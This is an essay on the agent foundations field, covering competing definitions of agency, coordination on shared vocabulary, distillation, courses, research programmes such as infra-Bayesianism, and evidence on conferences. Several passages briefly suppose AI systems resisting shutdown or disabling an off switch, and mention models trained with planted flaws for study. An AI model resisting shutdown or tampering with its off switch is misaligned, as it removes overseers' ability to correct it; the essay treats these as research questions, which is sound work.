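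*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations towards a much smaller set of target configurations, and continues to do so when disturbed. A computer that finds the square root of two by making repeated small corrections to a guess qualifies, because it will still reach the right answer if someone changes the guess halfway through. A tree qualifies because it keeps growing towards its full size after losing a branch. A satellite doesn't qualify, because a push moves it into a new orbit and it stays there.

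A house with a heater and a thermostat passes this test on a cold day. It tends towards 20 °C from many starting temperatures and recovers after someone opens a window. But Flint thinks there is often no answer to whether one component is the optimiser. Someone who is trying to get rich needs a liver, for example, but it makes little sense to ask whether the liver is optimising for money. He would rather "dissolve the concept of an optimizer" and ask only about the whole system. He also compares systems by how easily a tiny change can give them a new target, and suggests this property may be related to agency. A thermostat looks quite agent-like by that measure, since turning its dial gives the system a new target temperature.

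*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water perfectly, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. Matt MacDermott, a co-author of the paper, later proposed Reverse MATS.

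To make this precise, they use causal graphs with two layers. One layer contains ordinary variables, such as where a mouse decides to go and where it ends up. The other contains a "mechanism" for each variable, which determines how that variable depends on its causes. In their example, a mouse on an icy floor chooses between left and right, and slips the wrong way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability

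$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7,$$

and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If experimenters move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, it starts going left. The rule behind its choice responds to a change in what the choice leads to, and Kenton and colleagues take this response as the sign of an agent.

They applied the definition to thermostats. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent on its own. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

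| Definition | Is the thermostat an agent or optimiser? | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Yes, with a very low score | Nothing, though an ability to learn would raise the score |
| Flint | The question may have no answer | Asking about the whole heated house, which is an optimising system |
| Kenton and colleagues | No | Including the designers, who would adapt |

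The disagreement is partly about what a definition of agency should do. Flint's account leaves open which part of a system is the agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this a gap, whereas Flint thinks it is a mistake to expect an answer in every case. A reviewer of Flint's essay objected that it omits learning, by which the reviewer meant that an agent can steer many possible worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. The reviewer argued that without this condition, a theory of dangerous optimisation would have to cover pandemics and runaway global warming as well as AI, although these need very different solutions.

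The causal definition also has a problem, because whether it identifies an agent can depend on how the modeller draws the graph. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which builds on the definition, describes a case where the algorithm finds an agent when the graph includes mechanism variables but not when it omits them, although both graphs describe essentially the same situation. The paper replaces the yes-or-no classification with a degree of goal-directedness.

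### What this does to results

Suppose someone proves that every agent resists being switched off. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, this can't be true, because a thermostat is an agent and doesn't resist. Kenton and colleagues' causal definition removes this counterexample because it doesn't count a thermostat as an agent. But the theorem may then fail to cover the systems people worry about. The causal definition counts the process of training an AI with rewards as an agent, but generally not the finished AI, because its policy no longer changes. A company that understood "agent" in the everyday sense would wrongly apply the theorem to the model it was about to release.

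Language models complicate this further. People count as agents under the causal definition partly because they adjust when told that their actions now have different consequences. A chatbot will often adjust too, without being retrained. By the same test, a trained model might be an agent for changes it can learn about in conversation, but not for others.

Authors can avoid some of this trouble by stating the exact condition that a proof needs. For example, the theorem that Dovetail suggested its fellows extend applies to agents that can achieve every goal in a certain large set. A thermostat can't do that, so readers can apply the theorem correctly without agreeing on whether a thermostat is an agent.

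### Knowing what others know

According to *Defining optimization*, a page on Dovetail's wiki, the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimising system, and people tend to feel they know one when they see it. Even if everyone came to prefer the same definition, they might not start using it. For example, if five group leaders each read the same paper and privately decided that its definition was the best available, none would know that the others agreed, so each might keep using an older definition to be understood.

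What they lack is common knowledge. The philosopher David Lewis analysed the idea in his 1969 book *Convention*, and the mathematician Robert Aumann gave it a formal treatment in 1976. Let $E\varphi$ mean that everyone in a group knows the statement $\varphi$. Then $\varphi$ is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end:

$$C\varphi = E\varphi \wedge EE\varphi \wedge EEE\varphi \wedge \cdots$$

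Lewis explained why people don't have to work through an infinite list, which would be impossible. They only need an event that gives everyone reason to believe $\varphi$ and reason to believe that everyone else has noticed the event. An announcement in a full lecture room usually does both.

Aumann defined common knowledge in terms of what each person cannot rule out. The relevant situations are the actual one, every situation that someone in the group can't distinguish from it, every situation that someone can't distinguish from those, and so on. A statement is common knowledge if it is true in all of these situations.

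For example, suppose group A decides to adopt a definition and emails group B, but emails sometimes get lost. This one arrives, so both groups know about the decision. But A can't rule out that the email got lost, in which case B couldn't rule out that A had made no decision. A therefore doesn't know whether B knows, so the decision is not common knowledge. B could reply, but then B wouldn't know whether the reply arrived.

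### Why nobody moves first

This matters when a change only pays off if everyone makes it. Suppose that adopting a shared definition is worth 4 to a group if the four other groups adopt it too. Otherwise it is worth 0, because the group has rewritten its work in terms that the others don't all use. Keeping its own definition is always worth 3. If $p$ is the chance that all four others will adopt, a group gains by adopting only if

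$$4p > 3, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.75.$$

Suppose each group believes that every other group is 90% likely to adopt, independently of the rest. The chance that all four others do is $0.9^4$, or about 66%. Adopting is worth only 2.6 on average, so no group adopts, even though all five would be better off if they all did. A group would have to be just over 93% sure that each of the others will adopt before adopting was worthwhile.

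Public commitments can change this. If two groups publicly commit to the new definition, each of the remaining three is uncertain about only two others. The chance that both adopt it is 81%, which is high enough. With only one commitment, each remaining group would be uncertain about three others, and the chance that all three adopt it would be 73%, which is just too low.

Committing first is risky, but groups can avoid the risk by making a conditional promise. Each group could sign a statement that it will adopt the definition if all five sign. A group that signs gets a payoff of 4 if everyone else signs and still gets 3 if anyone refuses, so signing can't leave it worse off. The signatures have to be public, because otherwise each group would have to guess whether the others had signed.

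The example exaggerates the difficulty in one respect, since a definition that three groups share is usually of some use. It also assumes that groups keep their promises, but a researcher who finds a flaw in the shared definition will want to abandon it. No one seems to have tried a pledge like this in agent foundations.

### Common questions instead of common definitions

Nora Ammann, who favored narrow questions and broad methods, wanted the scope of the field to be common knowledge but did not ask for a single definition. This is easier than the invented pledge because nobody has to give up their vocabulary. An information theorist and a decision theorist could both study why a person is more of an agent than a thermostat, as long as each knows that the other considers this a central question. If they reached different conclusions, they would learn something about their methods.

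Shared test cases might be more practical than shared questions, which are still fairly abstract. Daniel Filan, an alignment researcher, pointed out that some definitions of optimisation would absurdly include a bottle cap, because it keeps the water molecules in a small region. Flint answered that a molecule outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in, so the capped bottle isn't an optimising system. *Defining optimization* also lists the bottle cap as a difficult case. Researchers with different definitions can all use the example, and a short, well-known list of such cases, showing how each definition classifies them, would probably be easier to agree on than a definition.

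### Distillation

Sharing questions doesn't help much if people can't follow one another's answers. *Research Debt* (Chris Olah and Shan Carter, 2017) compares poorly explained research to the debt programmers build up when they write code quickly and leave problems for later. Distillation, or rewriting existing research so that others can learn it faster, reduces this debt.

An author explains an idea once, but every reader has to work to understand it. Olah and Carter express the total effort for $N$ readers as roughly

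$$a + bN,$$

where $a$ is the effort of explaining and $b$ is the effort each reader needs. Suppose a paper in a field of 30 people takes each of the other 29 researchers ten hours to understand. A rewrite that cuts this to four hours saves 174 hours, so it is worthwhile even if it takes someone a month of full-time work.

The same calculation shows why distillation is harder to justify in a small field. More than 100,000 people read Olah's average blog post, so saving each of them one second saved almost 30 hours in total. An author with 29 readers would have to save each of them an hour to match that, and most of the 29 won't read the paper. The strongest case for distillation in agent foundations is therefore that it could help future newcomers and readers from other disciplines.

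Olah and Carter thought that many people wanted to do this work but lacked a career path, because their colleagues didn't see it as a real research contribution. They supported a journal, Distill, to help change that. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) describes the journal as a response to research debt in machine learning, where new methods appeared rapidly and there were no authoritative sources. Distill went on indefinite hiatus in 2021, and agent foundations doesn't seem to have a similar journal.

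Newcomers do some of the work instead, as Dovetail's first fellows did. A later fellow has been writing an explanation of computational mechanics, which studies the information a system must keep in order to predict a process. Writing an explanation is good practice and doesn't require an original result. But Olah and Carter argued that refining an idea can take as much understanding as discovering it, so a newcomer will usually need an expert to check the explanation.

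The Alignment Forum, a website where researchers publish much of their work, also covers distillation. *Distillation & Pedagogy* (Raemon, 2020) describes it there as a way to help newcomers build on earlier ideas. A topic page makes explanations easier to find, but someone still has to write them.

Readers can now ask a language model to explain a difficult paper, which should make it easier for each of them to understand. However, each reader gets a private explanation and doesn't know what the others have understood. The explanation may also repeat the paper's confusions in simpler words.

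### Courses

A course can create common knowledge among the people who take it, because they all know what the others have studied. MacDermott suggested a course on agent foundations in the broad sense, similar to BlueDot Impact's online courses on AI safety. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel thought it should show academics that conceptual work on alignment has substance. He compared its potential role to that of Euclid's geometry, which he thought had almost no direct applications but gave thinkers such as Descartes and Newton a model of successful theory.

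BlueDot's course grew out of a reading group in Cambridge. Newcomers left because they couldn't follow the discussion, and experienced members had to keep explaining the same concepts, so Richard Ngo and one of the organisers wrote a curriculum to teach the basics first. One version covered agent foundations, governance and careers in a single week, which is not enough time to learn much of the vocabulary of agent foundations.

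Gietelink Oldenziel has since helped to write a much longer course. *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* (Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2026) contains lecture notes, coding problems, and mathematical exercises with solutions from the course. The full-time course lasts a month and runs in person every second month for students with a strong background in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. It covers much more than agent foundations, including singular learning theory and data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to its training data.

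This is probably the closest thing the field has to a standard course. Its regular schedule suggests that people want it, but it doesn't fill the gap MacDermott described. An established academic is unlikely to give up a month for an unfamiliar subject, but could read the published notes.

Gergely and Kōshin, from the organisations ALTER and Monastic Academy, planned a lighter option, a six-week online mathematics course taking four hours a week, for people with the ability of a university mathematics student. It covered the first part of a path from classical learning theory to embedded agency and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to learn and decide when no single probability distribution describes one's uncertainty. After applications closed, they reported "a very promising number of submissions". This shows some demand, but not how many people finished the course or used what they learned.

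### A textbook, reading lists and a wiki

A textbook could reach people who never attend a course. The nearest example is *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Hutter and co-authors, which covers the line of research that began with AIXI. People outside the field use it, and it helps critics find the position they disagree with. For example, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* cites it as a recent statement of the view the paper disputes.

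No textbook seems to cover agent foundations in the broad sense. Olah and Carter doubted that one person could clear a field's research debt by writing a textbook, because nobody has enough energy to polish every idea from scratch. An author would also have to choose a definition of "agent" early on, or explain several, which would complicate every later chapter. A book with a different author for each research programme would be more realistic, but its chapters might use the same words in different senses.

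Reading lists are much easier to produce, and the field has several. The directory *Self-study* includes a guide to agent foundations made by Alignment Ecosystem Development. The guide is for people who expect that aligning a superintelligence will require well-specified proposals and strong theory. The organisers of AFFINE's seminar prepared their own learning materials with advice from experts, according to *Apply to Seminar to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*.

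The Moonshot Alignment Program organizes its research guide around five problems and advises readers to start with the one that suits their background. It calls the field "highly fragmented across different researchers" and asks newcomers to combine the scattered work. It also asks for biologically plausible definitions, meaning ones whose mechanisms could exist in a human brain. Legg and Hutter did not require this, and their ideal agent isn't even computable. Newcomers who start from different guides could therefore learn different standards for a good definition.

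Each of these guides may be useful to its readers. But a reading list creates common knowledge only if researchers can assume that others have read it, and with several lists in circulation they can't. It would help if the programmes agreed on even five texts to include in all their lists.

Dovetail has tried a wiki. *About this wiki* explains that the field is too interdisciplinary and unsettled to present clearly in a fixed order, so Altair wrote linked pages that let readers choose how much background they want. This format suits disputed terms because a page can change when a definition does. However, Altair was the wiki's only writer when he created it, and it is meant to explain Dovetail's research agenda and how that agenda fits into the field.

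A field-wide wiki would need contributors from several groups. As in the adoption example, each would have to expect the others to contribute, but the risk would be smaller because even a few good pages are useful. Altair's pages could be a starting point if other researchers added their own definitions and verdicts on the difficult cases.

### A new name for the field

Gietelink Oldenziel's question of whether the field needs a new name has become more pressing since 2023, because "agent" now often means a commercial AI system that carries out tasks. The AI Alliance, an industry group, uses the title *Agent foundations* for a collection of software components used to build such systems in areas like law and finance. Jagabathula and Lobel (2026) offer *Foundations of AI Agents*, a course at New York University's business school about AI and its use in companies. A student searching for the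 field could easily find these instead.

Research on "knowledge translation", the effort to get medical findings into practice, had a similar problem. *A cross-sectional study of the number and frequency of terms* found that authors in this young discipline used its terms inconsistently. Only a few terms appeared more often in articles on the subject than in other articles, so the vocabulary was of limited use for finding relevant work. Members of a field as small as agent foundations can ask colleagues what to read, but the outsiders they hope to recruit may have to rely on searching.

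Gergely and Kōshin called their subject "mathematical AI alignment", which is close to one of the names Gietelink Oldenziel had heard. That name avoids confusion with commercial agents, but it leaves out philosophical work and could include mathematics that has little to do with agency. Dovetail and Arb Research still use "agent foundations". If only half the field adopted a new name, people would have to search for both names, so the change would probably need the kind of public agreement described above. Adding a phrase such as "theory of agency for AI alignment" to titles and web pages would be a smaller change, but it wouldn't require anyone else to act.

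### Jargon and citations

Unfamiliar terms may also discourage people who do find the field. Martínez and Mammola (2021), in *Specialized terminology reduces the number of citations of scientific papers*, studied 21,486 articles on caves, a subject that attracts anthropologists, ecologists, geologists and zoologists, each with their own terminology (Daily Nous, *Jargon & Citation in Philosophy*, 2021). Articles with a higher proportion of jargon in the title and abstract received fewer citations.

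The result is relevant to agent foundations, which also mixes disciplines, but it doesn't prove that jargon drives readers away. An article about a single species of cave beetle will probably contain more specialist terms than one about caves in general, and fewer people will need to cite it, however well it is written. Citations also don't measure whether readers understood a paper. They are an especially poor measure for agent foundations, where much of the work appears in online posts.

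Other studies have mixed results. *Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science* tested common advice on writing abstracts and found that following about half of it, including the advice to be brief and clear, was associated with fewer citations. *Title, abstract and keywords*, a guide for authors, reports that papers with more common terms in their abstracts tend to have more citations. It recommends terms that are frequent in the related literature, some of which will be jargon to readers outside that field.

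These findings are compatible if familiar technical terms help readers find a paper while unfamiliar ones put them off. If so, agent foundations researchers can use technical language, but they should be most careful with terms that only their own group uses, particularly in titles and abstracts. Where mathematics or economics has an established term, they should use it. Flint did this when he explained that an optimising system is what mathematicians call a dynamical system with one or more attractors. The reviewer who criticised his essay could then compare his definition with the standard one and point out where he had misunderstood the existing theory.

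### The case against agreeing too soon

A shared vocabulary can also spread a mistake. *Why Agent Foundations?* describes engineers who want to stop a device from leaking information. If they had all agreed to define "no leak" as zero correlation, they would have understood one another, but the device would still have leaked. A field that agreed on the wrong definition of "agent" could spend years proving theorems about the wrong systems.

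The difficulty of coordinating on a shared definition also makes it hard to replace that definition with a better one. Suppose all five groups have adopted the shared definition, worth 4 to each. Someone then finds a better one, worth 5 to each group if they all switch and 0 to a group that switches without all the others. A group now has to be more than 80% sure that the other four will switch. If it again thinks each is 90% likely to do so, the chance that all four will is only 66%, so everyone stays with the worse definition. Real groups would also have to rewrite textbooks and courses.

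Some disagreements about agency concern what kind of concept it is, and a standard definition would settle them by stipulation. Flint thinks researchers should be cautious about treating "optimiser" as a basic concept, and *Measuring Goal-Directedness* treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. If the field had agreed in 2007 that an agent is any rule for choosing actions, fewer people might have looked for what distinguishes a person from a thermostat.

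Until the field agrees on definitions, every newcomer has to learn several vocabularies, and it can't wait for certainty. The history of computation suggests that agreement becomes safer when different definitions prove equivalent. The equivalence of Church's, Turing's and Post's definitions was good evidence that they had found the right concept. The three definitions of agents and optimisers give different answers even about whether a thermostat qualifies, so there is no comparable reason to choose one of them yet.

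Olah and Carter accepted that young ideas naturally go through a stage of research debt, and objected only to leaving them there. Researchers can reduce the confusion at this stage without agreeing on one definition of a term such as "agent". An author can say whose definition a paper uses and whether a thermostat counts as an agent under it. This takes a sentence or two and helps readers even if no other group does the same.

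## Communication between research groups

Research groups in agent foundations start from different assumptions, prove different kinds of statements and publish in different places. Even researchers who know exactly what another group means by "agent" may have no use for its results.

### Four research programmes

| Programme | Starts from | Typical result | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory and logic | An agent that can reason about its own code and that others may predict | A decision rule with a proven property, or a case where a rule fails | Alignment Forum, conference proceedings |
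| Learning-theoretic agenda | An agent that has to learn about an unknown environment | A limit on how much reward the agent loses while learning | Alignment Forum for the plans, academic papers for much of the mathematics |
| Natural abstractions | A world whose structure leads different minds to similar concepts | Conditions under which one mind's concepts must translate into another's | Mostly online posts |
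| Causal models | A diagram of which variables affect which | A test for whether a system is an agent, or has a reason to influence some variable | Mostly academic papers |

Abram Demski's recent papers on when an agent should trust a modified version of itself are typical of the first programme. One treats self-modification as a special kind of action whose effects are certain. Its successor allows that any action might disrupt the agent's reasoning.

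The temperature of a gas in a box is an example of a natural abstraction. Someone can measure it from any small part of the gas, and once they know it, that part gives them almost no more information about a distant part. John Wentworth and David Lorell look for conditions like these, under which two minds that summarise the same data well must have summaries that translate into each other.

Each research programme assumes something that another is still trying to establish. For example, to study whether an AI will leave its off switch alone, a researcher who works with causal models can draw a diagram of the switch, the AI's action and its reward, and prove that the AI has nothing to gain from touching the switch. But the proof takes the diagram as given. It leaves three questions to other programmes: whether the AI has a concept that corresponds to the switch (natural abstractions), whether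 it learns the right diagram from experience (learning theory), and whether it still leaves the switch alone after modifying itself (decision theory).

The existing results don't fit together well enough to fill these gaps. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) studied an agent that repeatedly chooses among actions and learns from what happens. Her results limit the agent's regret, which is how far its total reward falls short of what it could have guaranteed if it had known its situation from the start. In many cases, regret over $N$ rounds grows roughly like $\sqrt{N}$.

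If regret over $N$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{N}$, the agent loses no more than 100 units in 10,000 rounds, an average of 0.01 per round. But if rewards range from −1 to 1, that total allows 50 rounds in which the agent gets −1 when it could have had 1. An engineer who has to be sure that the AI never disables the switch can't use such a bound. The bound also limits only the agent's losses, not its beliefs, so two agents could satisfy it with very different models of the world.

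The setting has no lasting state for the agent to observe, so it is a poor fit for a switch that stays off. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) also covers problems in which one step affects the next. Some of its hypotheses predict only what follows one recommended action in each state. That is useful for an agent that can't model everything, but someone who works with causal diagrams would normally want to know what every action leads to.

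### Infra-Bayesianism and the economics of ambiguity

Other results are more closely related than they appear. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents in a world too complicated for any of their hypotheses to be exactly right. An ordinary Bayesian agent in that position can become confident in a false model. An infra-Bayesian agent considers a set of probability models and judges each choice by its worst expected result across the set.

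Economists have used the same basic rule since 1989, when Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published their theory of maxmin expected utility. Ceron and Vergopoulos (2020) describe it as one of the most prominent theories of decision under uncertainty. In both theories, if $\kappa$ is the set of models and $r(a)$ is the reward from choice $a$, the agent picks the choice that achieves

$$\max_a \min_{\nu \in \kappa} \mathbb{E}_\nu[r(a)].$$

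Suppose a bet pays 10, and the chance of winning lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6. Its lowest expected value is 3, so the agent prefers a sure 4. A Bayesian who settled on the midpoint, 0.45, would value the bet at 4.5 and take the bet instead.

The opposite bet, which pays 10 whenever the first one loses, has a worst expected value of 4. The two bets are worth 3 and 4 separately but always pay 10 together. An agent that can toss a fair coin to choose between them has a 50% chance of winning, whatever the true chance is, so this option is worth 5, more than the sure 4. As Kosoy points out, randomising can help an agent that prepares for the worst, although it never helps a Bayesian.

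People often behave a little like this. In the Ellsberg paradox, they value a bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls more than the same bet on an urn with an unknown mixture, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this preference, but a range around one half does.

#### What the newer theory adds

Kosoy added learning, in a setting where each action has its own set of possible outcome distributions and the agent doesn't know in advance which set belongs to which action. Her example is a program that sets a city's traffic lights every day. Residents' average total number of trips to the beach and the cinema is constant but unknown, so the program can learn it. The split between the two changes unpredictably, so the program prepares for the worst split. Her results still limit the program's regret in this case, where the standard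 theories she compares hers with don't apply.

Infra-Bayesianism also has its own rule for updating on evidence. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball and says whether it is yellow. If the ball is yellow, the agent receives 10. Otherwise, the agent bets on red or black and receives 10 if the bet is correct.

Before the draw, the agent compares two plans. If it plans to bet on black, it wins when the ball is black or yellow, which has probability 60/90, so that plan is worth 6.67. If it plans to bet on red, it wins when the ball is red or yellow. The probability of that could be as low as 30/90 if there are no yellow balls, so that plan is worth only 3.33. The agent therefore plans to bet on black.

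Then it hears that the ball isn't yellow. If it simply updates each model by Bayes' rule, the chance of black could be zero, while the chance of red is at least one in three. It now prefers red and abandons its plan, although the plan already covered this case.

The infra-Bayesian rule avoids this by keeping a record of what the agent would have received if the ball had been yellow. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, call this record an offset. If $k$ of the 60 balls are black, the agent now values black and red at

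$$\frac{10k}{90} + \frac{10(60-k)}{90} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{10 \cdot 30}{90} + \frac{10(60-k)}{90}.$$

The last term in each is the offset. Black is worth 6.67 for every $k$, while red is worth only 3.33 in the worst case, when $k = 60$. The agent keeps to its plan. The full rule then rescales both values, which doesn't change their order.

Economists have argued about this problem for a long time. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, treats choices over time as one of the main challenges for theories like maxmin expected utility. Georgalos (2021) argues in *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* that a theory in which people care about ambiguity has to relax either dynamic consistency (sticking to a plan when nothing unforeseen happens) or consequentialism (roughly, the principle that only outcomes that are still possible should matter). In these terms, infra-Bayesianism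 keeps dynamic consistency and gives up consequentialism, because the offset depends on something that can no longer happen.

The newer theory also covers environments that respond to the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a clear box containing $1,000. The closed box contains a million dollars only if a reliable predictor expected the agent to leave the clear one. Aryal and colleagues wrote what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning program, and it found the best strategy for Newcomb's problem. It also had lower worst-case regret than ordinary learning programs in an uncertain environment, but this result is mostly a check that the program works, since it was designed to do well in the worst case. The program handles only simple problems with finitely many outcomes and no lasting state.

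#### What a reader of one literature would miss

Someone who read only the economics of ambiguity could miss the learning guarantees and the treatment of predictors in alignment posts. Readers of only those posts could miss the long debate in economics about which principle to give up, and experiments like Georgalos's on how people actually choose.

Kosoy knows the economics of ambiguity, and her thesis cites Gilboa and Schmeidler's paper as a classic, but her readers may not follow the reference. Aryal and colleagues compare their work with three neighbouring subjects, and the economics of ambiguity isn't one of them. They do discuss imprecise probability, the wider study of sets of probabilities, which the original series of posts, *Infra-Bayesianism*, explicitly built on.

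An economist would have a harder time reading that series. In a reader's guide, Adam Shimi called the posts "really dense" and attributed this to their textbook style and advanced mathematics. A later teaching series, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, starts with ordinary reinforcement learning, which should help computer scientists more than economists.

Translation between the learning-theoretic agenda and academic learning theory has gone better. In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), Kosoy thanks the learning theorist Shay Moran for suggesting she look at "apple tasting", a problem in which a learner finds out whether an apple is good only by biting it. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) cites Kosoy's Alignment Forum posts, mainstream papers on online learning, and work on programs that cooperate after reading each other's code. Academics who read papers like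 this can find the forum posts without having heard of the forum before.

### Regular contact or deep expertise

Nora Ammann's case for a variety of perspectives on agency depends on communication between research groups, because people with different perspectives can't correct one another if they never meet. She wanted the field to create places for them to meet regularly. She also wanted close exchange with empirical alignment research, including interpretability, tests of AI models, and concrete proposals for alignment.

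She had found Evan Hubinger's idea of "model organisms" useful for this. These are AI models that researchers train to have a flaw so that they can study it. For example, someone with a new definition of "goal" could apply it to a model with a planted goal and see whether the definition identifies it. A failed test would reveal a problem much sooner than years of theoretical work might, though passing wouldn't prove the definition right.

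Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel put more weight on the small groups of specialists he wanted to fund, which he called "pockets of deep expertise". Such a group may have solved three parts of a problem but not the fourth. Outsiders then see no progress, because the group can't yet answer the question they care about. If it has to justify itself to them every few months, the group may abandon a good approach just before it works.

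A group on the wrong track looks much the same from outside as one on the right track. Gietelink Oldenziel acknowledged that many people who claim deep expertise don't have it, and that some are frauds. Isolation protects them too. Someone who knows a neighbouring subject well is more likely to notice such problems, which gives some support to Ammann's position.

Regular contact can also make people think alike. Suppose that five groups choose their approaches independently, and each has a 30% chance of choosing one that works. The chance that at least one succeeds is

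$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%.$$

If frequent meetings lead all five groups to adopt the same approach, that approach needs more than an 83% chance of working for the field to be better off. But contact helps if the groups keep their different approaches and only warn each other about known mistakes. If these warnings raise each group's chance of success to 40%, the chance that at least one group succeeds rises to 92%.

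I think the two views are compatible. Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel both wanted the field to make many different bets, and a group can keep its own approach while explaining it to others once or twice a year. Gietelink Oldenziel doesn't seem to want isolation either. He persuaded Daniel Murfet to look at alignment and has since worked on a conference and its journal.

### Conferences and proceedings

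The smaller of the field's two regular series of meetings is called Agent Foundations. Iliad, the organisation that ran applications, planned the third conference for about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh from 2 to 6 March 2026. Its topics included decision theory, logical induction, learning theory, abstractions and causality, which covered all four programmes in the table. The conference was small enough for everyone to talk to everyone else over the five days.

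The ILIAD conferences are larger and cover a wider range of mathematical work on alignment. About 120 people attended the first, in Berkeley in 2024. The organisers of the second, ILIAD 2025, listed subjects including singular learning theory, causal incentives and debate between AI systems. They used an "unconference" format, in which participants propose and lead their own sessions. The third, ILIAD 2026, kept the format and was due to take place in early August with more than 100 people. This format is good for starting conversations, but people may choose sessions on subjects they already know.

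The first conference also led to a set of published papers. In *Proceedings of ILIAD*, Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025) wrote that they wanted to connect the Alignment Forum with academia. Some academics consider alignment work sloppy and prone to reinventing existing ideas, while some alignment researchers consider academia slow, too concerned with credentials and unwilling to face hard problems. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel found substantial truth in many of these criticisms.

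The first issue contained nine papers and took more than eight months. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel were satisfied with the number and quality of submissions, but thought the process should have taken two months at most. They asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two others, chosen at random, so reviewers often got work outside their expertise. This made some researchers read other programmes' work carefully, which they might not have done otherwise. It probably also produced weaker reviews, since a newcomer to a programme may not see which step is doubtful.

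For the second issue, they planned to pay about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an exceptional one. Each paper would have two abstracts, one by its authors and one by a reviewer. The reviewer would write the summary they would have liked to read before starting, including whether the paper was worth the effort. The reviewer's abstract could help readers from other programmes most, because authors often don't know which parts outsiders find obscure.

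Jess Riedel said that the proceedings would accept reviews and taxonomies, and that he would "love to see" a paper comparing definitions of "agent" from academia and the Alignment Forum. His test was whether at least a few researchers would find a paper much more useful than existing ones. This policy gives researchers a reason to write papers that translate between groups' terminology, which a journal that requires new results would reject.

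### Do meetings lead to joint work?

Nobody seems to have counted the collaborations that began at these conferences, and those that can be traced seem to have resulted more from months of weekly meetings on longer projects than from a conference. Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport joined a project that Demski led at AI Safety Camp in spring 2025 and became co-authors of his ILIAD 2024 paper, which he had already drafted. Rapoport, having worked on one research programme, later helped a new team contribute to another by mentoring the 14 other people who wrote the infra-Bayesian learning program.

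Demski has also made use of Sam Eisenstat's theory of how concepts form, which he reviewed in detail in November 2025. He hopes that theories of this kind will help researchers define agency and corrigibility in a way that survives a change in an AI's model of the world, such as when the diamond-making AI learns quantum mechanics. In this case one programme could supply what another lacks, although the definitions don't exist yet.

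#### A randomised experiment at Harvard

Other fields offer better evidence on whether meetings cause collaborations. *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment run with Harvard Medical School as part of a competition for up to $800,000 in medical imaging grants. Applicants had to attend one of three evening events. The organisers randomly assigned the 402 participants to rooms of about 30 to 40 people, where they discussed posters of their ideas for 90 minutes.

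Of the pairs who had been in different rooms on the same evening, 0.16% applied for a grant together, compared with 0.28% of pairs in the same room, an increase of 75%. Nineteen same-room pairs applied together, and about 11 would have been expected to at the different-room rate. The estimate is only just statistically significant, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

All participants also received a booklet with everyone's posters and contact details, so the people in other rooms had the same written information, but meeting in person still made a difference. Agent foundations researchers publish much of their work openly, and this result suggests that publishing doesn't replace talking to each other.

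#### A conference that never happened

In 2012, Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting less than 48 hours before the start. *Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Leon and McQuillin, 2018) used the already published programme to identify who would have been there. It compared their later papers with those of participants in other years, using a similar meeting that went ahead as a control. The data covered 17,467 academics.

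The cancellation reduced a participant's chance of later writing with another participant by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16%. By a simpler calculation, 76 pairs of co-authors never formed. The loss was clearest for people at different institutions, who had fewer other chances to meet.

Participants in the cancelled meeting didn't clearly publish fewer papers in total, and some seem to have found other co-authors. But joint papers by people from that meeting appeared in journals ranked five places lower on average than the journals that published joint papers by people whose conferences took place. A conference may therefore matter more for finding the right collaborator than for producing more papers.

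#### What to expect in agent foundations

The 120 people at the first ILIAD formed 7,140 possible pairs, about as many pairs as shared a room at Harvard. If the effect were the same, the conference would lead to about nine extra collaborations. The 35 people planned for Carnegie Mellon would form 595 pairs, which implies less than one extra collaboration. The political science estimate implies that about three people at ILIAD, and at most one at Carnegie Mellon, would find a co-author they would otherwise have missed.

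These figures are only a rough guide. ILIAD lasts for days, which should help, but the Harvard scientists had an extra reason to collaborate because they needed a partner to apply for money. Many agent foundations researchers already know each other, so fewer new pairs can form at a meeting. But in a field of a few dozen people, even one good collaboration a year would be worthwhile.

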